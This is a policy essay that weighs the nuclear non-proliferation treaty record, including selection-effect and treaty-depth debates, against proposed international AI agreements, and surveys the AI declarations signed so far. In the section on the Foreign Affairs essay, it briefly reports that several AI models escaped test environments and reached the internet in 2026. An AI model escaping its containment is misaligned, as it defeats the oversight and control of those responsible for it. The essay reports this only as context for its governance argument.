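# What the record of nuclear treaties implies for international agreements on AI

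## The nuclear treaty record and the kinds of AI agreement proposed

Most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Almost every state now belongs to it, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence often point to that record, and some have proposed agreements that copy parts of the treaty. Their main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Whether the record helps their case depends on how much of the restraint the treaty caused, and researchers still disagree about this.

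### What the NPT requires

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles and divides states into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

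Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. No article limits the weapons the five may build for themselves.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning the declarations, material accounting and inspections used to check whether nuclear material is going into weapons. These safeguards cover all fissionable material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear work. The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept them for their own plants. The article also bars every member from supplying fissionable material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless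 the material comes under safeguards.

In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members agree to share equipment and know-how. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that peaceful use may include national plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. A state can therefore comply with the treaty and still come very close to having a weapon.

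The other commitment made in return is Article VI, which requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no timetable. Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing state must describe those events, but it judges for itself whether they justify leaving. Article X also called for a conference after 25 years to settle how long the treaty should last, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

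The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. A historian of the agency notes in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War. The IAEA helps states run nuclear technology safely and checks that civilian material stays in civilian use. Under its basic safeguards agreements, inspectors work from what a state declares. In the 1990s the agency learned that this approach had missed secret plutonium extraction in Romania and North Korea and a covert weapons programme in Iraq. It responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more data and quicker access. By Asterisk's count, 140 states have the protocol in force. Adoption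 is voluntary because the IAEA cannot impose terms that a state has not accepted.

### The record that needs explaining

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight countries likely to gain such capabilities within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow soon after, as the cost of a weapon fell by a factor of two to five.

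Half the countries on McNamara's list eventually built the bomb (China, India, Israel and South Africa, which later dismantled its six warheads), so the forecast was not foolish. It was wrong about Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, and above all about the many states expected to follow them. Today's nine nuclear states are the five recognised powers plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. North Korea joined, and in 2003 became the only member to announce its withdrawal. According to Asterisk, about two dozen other countries keep some ability to build a weapon as a hedge.

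The NPT looked weak at first. France and China stayed out until 1992, and several states with active weapons programmes declined to join in the early years. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Membership rose from 46 to 91 by 1975 and is now 191 by his count.

Researchers offer several explanations for the low number of nuclear states:

- The treaty and its inspections may have reassured neighbours who would otherwise have armed against each other.
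- The superpowers leaned on their allies, offering protection to those who gave up the bomb and threatening to withdraw it from those who did not.
- Exporters tightened their controls on nuclear materials and equipment after India's test of 1974.
- Sanctions and force raised the price of trying, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.
- A norm grew up against acquiring the weapon, alongside the older taboo on using it.
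- Some governments gave up for reasons of their own: Sweden and Switzerland because of the expense, Argentina and Brazil after their return to democracy.
- Many members may never have wanted the bomb, in which case the membership roll mostly reflects who chose to join (a selection effect).

These explanations can all be partly true, and the disagreement is over how much each one matters. Robichaud suspects that the norm matters most. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval republished in Russian, gives more weight to superpower pressure and cost than to international institutions. In both accounts, a state that was determined to have the bomb and could bear the cost usually got it.

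### Denial, mutual limits and a general halt

All of this is evidence about how to keep more countries from getting a weapon that others already have. Only some AI proposals have that aim. Others would restrain the leading countries, or all countries, and the count of nine nuclear states is much less useful for judging those proposals.

Denial is the closest to the NPT. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, an account of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, reports that Haydn Belfield, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement modelled on the treaty in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful AI chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar proposal, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together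 restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members. The last two commitments follow Article IV and the export clause of Article III fairly closely. But the NPT permanently limits nuclear-weapon status to states that had tested a weapon before 1967, whereas under Belfield's proposal a state could in principle qualify to hold chips by passing better laws. That might make the scheme easier to accept, or it might just shift the argument to who decides whether a state's laws are adequate.

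Mutual limits are a matter for the countries leading in AI, currently the United States and China. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for an international AI treaty with inspections, modelled on the American and Soviet arms deals of the Cold War, according to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026). The history of those deals is more relevant to his idea than NPT membership is, and it is less encouraging. Arms control slowed the build-up, but the two arsenals still held 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended, according to Asterisk.

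AI rivals may also not face the same incentives as nuclear rivals did. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating although both would gain from cooperating. Players who meet repeatedly can settle into cooperation, and Kluth says Cold War deterrence had that kind of stability. He thinks AI is changing too fast for similar stability to develop. He compares it instead to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race at each other and may crash by miscalculation.

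A general halt would bind leaders and latecomers alike. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards AI much smarter than humans as a likely cause of human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set their limits by training compute, the amount of computing work that goes into making a model, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP):

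- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and monitoring;
- below 10²² FLOP, training is free.

DeepSeek-R1, a publicly available Chinese model, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ceiling is below what some existing systems have used. The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and could even disrupt the projects of states that refused to stop.

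Scher and colleagues want every country to join their halt because a pause by the United States alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement would perhaps last a couple of years before somebody else did. The halt therefore needs both a working limit between rivals and a working denial regime, and it inherits the weaknesses of both. It would be easier to amend than the NPT, which requires a majority of all members, including every recognised nuclear power and every state on the IAEA's board. The halt would leave changes to a small council that starts with the United States and China. That seems wise for a technology that moves this quickly, although the other members would have to accept rules that two governments can rewrite.

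The nearest nuclear precedent for a general halt is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute its failure to a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. They add that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, a denial agreement for AI may also have to wait until the United States and China reach some understanding with each other.

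As of early October 2026, no government had accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI. In September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue, and the Associated Press reported that American technology firms had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but neither step limits what anyone may train. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. A year later, Kluth described a United States that believes it is narrowly ahead and sees no need to slow down, and a China that cannot ease off while it is behind, which gives little reason to think the political will now exists.

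### Whether the nuclear comparison helps at all

Many specialists think that anyone drafting an AI agreement should disregard the nuclear precedent. The most systematic defence of using it is Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Her main finding is that most of what these works take from the comparison does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear history provides terms for describing strategic rivalry, its failures serve as warnings, and its bolder plans make bold plans for AI easier to discuss. Hatz also considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

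That argument supports studying the comparison but gives only weak support for copying the treaty. Hatz's sample also leans towards writers who find the comparison useful, because she included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. Writers who thought the comparison pointless were unlikely to be included. She answers several of them, including Klyman and Piliero (*AI and the A-bomb*, 2024), but their works are not among the 43 in the sample.

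The most common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 critique, is based on this objection, which is strong because the NPT required most of its members to give up little. For most of them, Robichaud says, nuclear weapons had little value as military assets or political tools, and Article IV let them keep their reactors. A state that gave up advanced AI chips would lose something useful to most of its economy. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the observation that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is also why states are investing heavily in it. On either view, an AI treaty would be deeper than the NPT was for most of its members, meaning that it would require states to depart further from what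 they would otherwise do.

AI's generality also makes inspection harder. IAEA safeguards depend on distinguishing peaceful nuclear activity from weapons work. Robichaud, who is sympathetic to the nuclear comparison, concedes that this distinction would not be enough for AI, because safety researchers worry just as much about a powerful civilian system escaping control.

Critics also point out that private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments made the bomb and still hold it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. But she also cites the view that nuclear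 weapons offer no parallel to the public release of a powerful model. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. Daalder, in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, draws the opposite lesson from private ownership. No government lets a company own a nuclear weapon, so he wants states to control AI as they control nuclear technology. His argument does not settle whether they still could.

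The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and reached the internet, but the essay argues that these incidents are too remote from daily life, and have done too little damage so far, to sustain political pressure for oversight. Robichaud is more willing to wait, because the nuclear rules were weak for years and grew stronger after shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. That took about three decades, and AI developers are unlikely to give regulators that long.

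The essay also argues that admirers of the nuclear order credit it with successes that are still disputed. This objection does not depend on any difference between AI and uranium. If most NPT members would have gone without nuclear weapons anyway, 190 states could join an AI treaty with little effect on the race among the few that want to compete.

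## Why high membership does not show that a treaty restrains

A treaty's members can look far better behaved than non-members even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the world has 100 states and that 20 of them want a certain weapon. Each year, a state that wants the weapon has a 30% chance of pursuing it, and any other state has a 1% chance. Diplomats then open a treaty against the weapon. The 80 uninterested states give up almost nothing by joining, so 90% of them join. Only 10% of the 20 interested states do. Suppose also that the treaty does not change any state's chance of pursuing the weapon.

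The treaty now has 74 members, of which 72 never wanted the weapon and two do. About 1.8% of members pursue the weapon each year, compared with about 21% of the 26 non-members. The whole gap is a selection effect, but anyone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that membership cuts pursuit almost twelvefold.

In a changed version of the example, other governments pressure the reluctant states, and ten more of the 20 join. Membership also now has an effect, because inspections and the fear of discovery cut the yearly rate among members that want the weapon from 30% to 15%.

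| | Treaty with no effect | Treaty that halves pursuit by interested members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 74 | 84 |
| Members that want the weapon | 2 | 12 |
| Yearly pursuit among members | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Yearly pursuit among outsiders | 21.1% | 15.5% |
| Expected pursuits a year, all states | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The treaty that works looks less effective because more of its members want the weapon, so they pursue it more often. The gap in pursuit rates between members and outsiders has narrowed from about 19 percentage points to 12.5, yet the expected number of pursuits worldwide is 1.8 a year lower. The gap therefore does not measure the treaty's effect, and it can even shrink as the effect grows. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare how often interested states pursue the weapon inside the treaty (15%) and outside it (30%), but governments don't usually announce their interest.

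### Compliance and depth

High compliance can mislead in the same way as high membership. In the early 1990s several scholars, among them Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, found that states mostly keep the treaties they sign, with very little enforcement. They attributed breaches to vague wording, weak administrations and economic upheaval, and concluded that consultation and technical help work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply, but not that consultation and technical help work better than punishment.

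A clean compliance record may only mean that the treaty required little. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates this with school orchestras. A school board member who wants to defend cuts to music teaching goes to concerts in two districts and counts the mistakes. Her own district's orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, yet they make no more mistakes than the others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose what to commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

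A treaty's depth is how much it changes what states would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest comparing a treaty's terms with the situation at the time of signing, or with the earlier trend carried forward. They admit that both measures are crude. By these measures, some famous agreements look shallow. SALT I, the first American and Soviet agreement on strategic arms, froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers and let submarine-launched missiles increase. SALT II left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals usually credited to the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it.

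The record of a shallow treaty is a poor guide to how a deep one would fare. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two states that each charge 100% tariffs. Each gains by cheating on a deal while the other keeps to it. A deal to cut tariffs by 5% holds if a state that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%, but the reason behind them is more general. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to rise as well.

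Real cases fit the model reasonably well. The Washington naval treaty, which the great powers negotiated after the First World War, was unusually ambitious for an arms agreement, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Rules on oil pollution from tankers worked poorly from 1954 to 1978, when they limited discharges at sea. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked a certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. It helped that inspectors can check a tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues treat inspection and punishment as complements.

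The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are awkward cases for these critics. One of these treaties, START, cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40% without any provision for enforcement. The critics answer that the cuts may have been shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system that built the missiles no longer existed. That may be true of START, but if critics can always find a reason why a successful treaty was shallow, no success will ever count against their theory.

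### Two estimates of one IMF rule

The most detailed argument about whether a treaty restrains its members or only selects states that would comply anyway concerns the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII, a state can promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current dealings with foreigners. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005) used the same data, which cover up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997, and concluded in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the rule restrains states much less than this gap suggests.

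The raw figures resemble the invented example. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the improvement came before states signed. Among states that would eventually sign, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. After allowing for measurable economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish the behaviour of states in those four years from that of states that had already signed. Part of the explanation is that the IMF generally urges governments to sign only after they have removed their restrictions.

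Causes that nobody can measure are harder to account for. A government that comes to believe in open markets will probably lift its restrictions and also sign Article VIII, but no dataset records that change in belief. Von Stein therefore used separate equations for a state's propensity to sign, for restrictions among signatories and for restrictions among non-signatories, each with an error term that stands for everything unmeasured. If the unmeasured causes of signing are related to the unmeasured causes of restricting, an ordinary regression's estimate of the treaty's effect includes their influence. She estimated the correlation between them at −0.53 among signatories, meaning that the unmeasured causes that made states more likely to sign also tended to make them less likely to restrict. The correlation among non-signatories was −0.34, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. She concluded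 that the legal commitment had little effect by itself.

In their reply to von Stein, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that a treaty can both select its members and restrain them. Ratification takes political effort, and breaking a ratified promise damages a government's reputation, so the governments that sign will mostly be those that expect to comply. If circumstances change and they want to break the promise, the risk to their reputation still gives them a reason to keep it. The treaty may also cause some of the good behaviour before signing, if governments reform in order to qualify. Von Stein had considered a version of that argument and doubted it, partly because states were more likely to restrict payments in later years than in the year they signed.

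In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins read von Stein's corrected estimate as 13 points, which is half the original figure but not close to zero. They attribute most of the drop to other choices she made, especially how she allowed for the time since a state's last restriction. When they ran her model with the hidden correlations set to zero, the estimated effect in the first year after a restriction was 13.7 points. Letting the correlations vary lowered it to 9.8, so on that test selection accounts for about four points. They also object that one variable in her signing equation predicts signing almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable however much data it has.

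Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each state that signed with one that looked the same beforehand but did not sign. Most non-signatories were unsuitable as matches, because the average new signatory had an estimated 43% chance of signing and the average candidate for comparison had 2%. Simmons and Hopkins found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. They also tried to measure political will by whether a government had opened its capital markets or joined the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 4 to 43).

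That interval easily includes 13, so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Simmons and Hopkins also acknowledge that matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Their argument that treaties can both select and restrain is more secure than either set of numbers, so evidence of selection does not show that a treaty is useless.

Finance treaties may also be more likely than arms treaties to show effects. Governments accept Article VIII partly to reassure markets, and investors can punish backsliding without waiting for other states to organise a response. Arms treaties have no equivalent to these investors. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) synthesises 224 studies of many kinds of treaty and finds that trade and finance are the exceptions. In other fields, including security, human rights and the environment,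 an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. That agrees with Downs and colleagues, who used a quite different method. The selection problem remains, because a synthesis can correct for selection only as well as the studies it includes.

### Estimates for the nuclear treaty

NPT membership grew as one would expect from the invented example. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter 2010) reports a study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar of when states joined between 1968 and 2000. States joined fairly quickly if their surroundings were safe or they would have struggled to build a weapon, while those with more to give up tended to join late.

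Case studies also suggest that many states decided against nuclear weapons before they joined the treaty. Etel Solingen studied nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most decisions to stay non-nuclear came before ratification, including those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons after joining. Jacques Hymans argues that the treaty appears to work because few leaders have wanted nuclear weapons. Potter finds this evidence suggestive, but it comes from only 13 states, and he would want studies of more countries before ruling out a modest effect.

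Statistical studies are split on whether NPT membership is linked to less nuclear proliferation. Of 13 such studies counted by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to Daniel Bressler's article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Part of the disagreement may be about which stage of a weapons programme the treaty affects. Philipp Bleek, whose work Potter reviews, found that signing made no difference to whether a state started a programme, but that members were less likely to finish one.

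In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from the preferences of the states that joined it. Nobody can observe how much a government wants the bomb, so they estimated each state's probability of ratifying the treaty and put this into a model with other characteristics. Together, these should capture the state's preferences about nuclear weapons. They then paired observations of countries in particular years that looked very similar in the model, except that one country belonged to the treaty and the other did not. In the matched data, a state outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. Members were also less likely to acquire the bomb.

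A sixfold gap is weak evidence by itself, since the gap in the invented example was twice as large even though the treaty was useless. Its value as evidence depends on whether the matching removed the difference in how much states wanted the weapon. To estimate roughly how badly the matching would have to fail for a useless treaty to show a sixfold gap, suppose again that 30% of interested states and 1% of other states pursue the weapon each year. To get Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, about one in five of the matched outsiders would have to want the bomb, against about one in 200 of the matched members. That is a big difference to remain between states that a model has paired for their similarity. Other rates would give other numbers, but Fuhrmann and Lupu also concluded from their own tests that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

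A smaller hidden difference could still explain part of the gap, and there is good reason to expect one, because a government planning a secret programme tries to look like one that isn't. Historians are unsure when some programmes began and ended, and so few states have built the bomb that reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's findings. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever isolate the treaty's effect. That assessment seems right. The study makes it harder to believe that the NPT did nothing, but it can't establish that the treaty cut the pursuit of nuclear weapons by five-sixths.

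### How a treaty can bind a later government

The invented example ignores change over time, as does much of the argument about selection. In his CSIS article, Bressler describes three ways a state can become a member. The willing joiner never wanted nuclear weapons, so it gains access to civilian technology without giving up anything it valued. The reluctant joiner wanted them but joined because of pressure from allies, the offer of technology and the fear of becoming an outcast. Inspections and the threat of punishment then restrain it. In the third case, one government joins willingly, but a later government wants nuclear weapons and regrets that the state joined.

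That later government can leave the treaty, but to do so it has to expel the inspectors, which reveals its plans to every rival while the weapon is still unfinished. It can also cheat and risk discovery. Either way, it faces sanctions or attack sooner than a state that never joined. So a treaty may be shallow for a country when it signs and deep for the same country twenty years later, even though the text has not changed. A researcher who classified that country as a willing joiner would be right about its motives for signing but wrong about the treaty's later effect.

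It is uncertain how often this has happened. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an earlier article by Bressler, no state has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. But Iraq, a member whose secret programme the inspectors had missed, may have been less than a year from a test when war exposed the programme in 1991. CSIS also points out that successful deterrence leaves no trace, because its result is a programme that no government started. However, there would be the same lack of evidence if the treaty had deterred nobody.

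Inspections constrain a new government, and domestic groups can too. The operators of nuclear power stations stand to lose if their country breaks the rules, so they may press its leaders to comply. A treaty can also strengthen officials who already opposed the bomb. But a new government can still break a promise it inherited. In work on the IMF's Article VIII, T. Camber Warren and co-authors found that a country's likelihood of complying changes when the political orientation of its executive shifts to the left or right.

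### When an AI treaty would do more than sort states

The states that matter most for an AI agreement are racing states, those that would build or back frontier systems as fast as they could without one. A long list of signatures on an AI declaration is weak evidence of restraint if the racing states haven't signed. An agreement has to include some states that would rather stay out, or it will only separate those that would have held back anyway from those that wouldn't. The reluctant states will need a reason to join, such as pressure, a benefit they can't get elsewhere, or confidence that their rivals will also be bound.

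The terms also have to make those members give something up. Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has duties to meet. If drafters set the threshold above anything that members plan to train, every member will comply, and the treaty will resemble the early missile agreement that froze launchers at their existing numbers. The general halt that Scher and colleagues propose, with a ceiling that some existing models already exceed, would require much larger changes from members. The reasoning of Downs and colleagues implies that it would need correspondingly heavy penalties, and a state that expects advanced AI to decide its place in the world has more to gain from cheating than one that wants to protect its farmers. A treaty that copied the NPT's wide membership and left punishment to any state that chose to impose it would be poorly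 suited to deterring such cheating.

Drafters may therefore have to accept fewer members to get deeper cooperation. Downs and colleagues observe that many deeply cooperative agreements have few members and that large ones tend to be shallow, although they say they do not know whether this trade-off always holds. For a race between two or three leaders, a narrow, strict agreement would probably do more at first than a universal, mild one, but it would last only until an outsider could catch up.

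That is one reason to want the uninterested states as members too. A country that can't afford frontier AI now may be able to in a few years, under a government with different ambitions, and signing will never be easier than while it has nothing to give up. Some NPT members may have joined in this position. But the treaty could restrain a later government only because leaving or cheating was likely to be noticed and to have serious consequences. If an AI pledge had no inspectors, a government could abandon it without having to expel anyone, so the change might go unnoticed. To bind a successor, an AI agreement would need monitoring that a government could not end quietly, or benefits that stop when it leaves, such as a supply of chips on which its own companies depend. When a reader asked Bressler about AI treaties, he noted that what is feasible depends on the technology's inputs, and that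 because the inputs to advanced AI are not fissile material, compliance would have to be checked by different means.

It would also be hard to tell whether such a treaty was working. Researchers have several decades of data on around 190 states for the NPT, and they still disagree about whether it works. With only a handful of racing states, there would be almost no similar non-members to compare with members, so the evidence would have to come from individual decisions. If a government joined and then cancelled a training run above the threshold that it had already paid for, while its rivals could still have gone ahead, that would be stronger evidence that the treaty worked than another hundred signatures.

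## Who has joined AI agreements so far, and what they gave up

None of the main international agreements on AI that existed by early December 2026 required a government to cancel a training run, withdraw a weapon or close a laboratory. We can still use them as a small test of whether such agreements mostly attract states with little to give up. The most important states for this test are the United States and China, along with Russia, one of the main developers of AI weapons.

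### What the leading powers have signed

Some of the broadest agreements come from a series of general AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and agreed to keep talking. In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU went slightly further and promised to work out at what point a model's risks would become severe. China attended but did not sign. At a February 2026 summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, again including the United States and China, signed a declaration. According to an AFP report in Daily Sabah (2026), it called for secure and trustworthy AI but contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives.

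The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only treaty in the group. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows signatures from September 2024 onwards. Countries that join would have to keep their AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Irish Tech News lists the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU among the first to sign. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, 16 countries and the EU signed in the first year, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania have signed since. China and Russia have not signed, but the convention was open only to the Council's members and to states that had helped to draft it, so their absence is weak evidence of what terms they would accept.

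A state racing to develop AI could join the convention and keep racing, because the convention requires least in the areas where competition would be fiercest. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and lets members exempt anything they do to protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet in use. For private companies, each government may either apply the convention's principles or take other suitable measures.

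A signature alone does not bind a state to the convention's terms either. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, before it comes into force. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch database has entries up to at least June but gives no date on which the convention took effect for the EU. The EU had adopted its own AI Act two years before it ratified, like the IMF members that lifted their payment restrictions before signing Article VIII.

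In 2023 the United States also launched a political declaration on the military use of AI. Governments that endorse it say they will test their systems, train the people who use them, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It has no legal force, and the Pentagon's own rules already contained much of it, so the United States gave up very little by writing it.

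### What they have refused

Leading powers have declined to join some AI agreements that demanded little of them, so they care about more than how much a text demands. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended in a general declaration that about 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain objected at least partly because it found the declaration too thin. Its government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

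The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have lost support as their texts have become more specific. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, called for making responsible use a priority. The Spanish Foreign Ministry describes the second text, from Seoul in 2024, as a set of principles on international law, human control and accountability. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counts more than 50 endorsements for the first text and more than 60 for the second. The United States endorsed both, but China did not endorse the Seoul text.

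The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration. Ten more have joined since, according to the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The United States, China and Russia have not joined. RSIS notes that at least one of the United States and China had backed every earlier REAIM text.

The A Coruña text contains 20 principles, none legally binding. They include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. States would also share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". The text is more concrete than the call from The Hague, but a government could still sign it and change nothing.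 Several people at the summit told reporters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, according to The Sun Malaysia. The fall in support may therefore have had more to do with those tensions than with the principles.

In December 2025, 167 states in the General Assembly voted for a resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States and Russia voted against it, together with Israel, North Korea and Burundi, even though its main practical step was to arrange informal talks in Geneva. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

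A second resolution demanded human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in opposing it. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, when they told other NPT members that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

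Some of these disputes are about who should run the talks. In November 2026, a UN committee voted only 79 to 57 for a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States objected, and so did the EU, even though it generally favors AI rules.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human control, are the only subject on which many governments have asked for a more demanding agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports that the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution on these weapons that year. The 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee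 resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument.

The General Assembly can pass such resolutions by majority, but they aren't binding. The main talks are in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress, because any ban would need a definition. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries then proposed that the members start negotiating rules.

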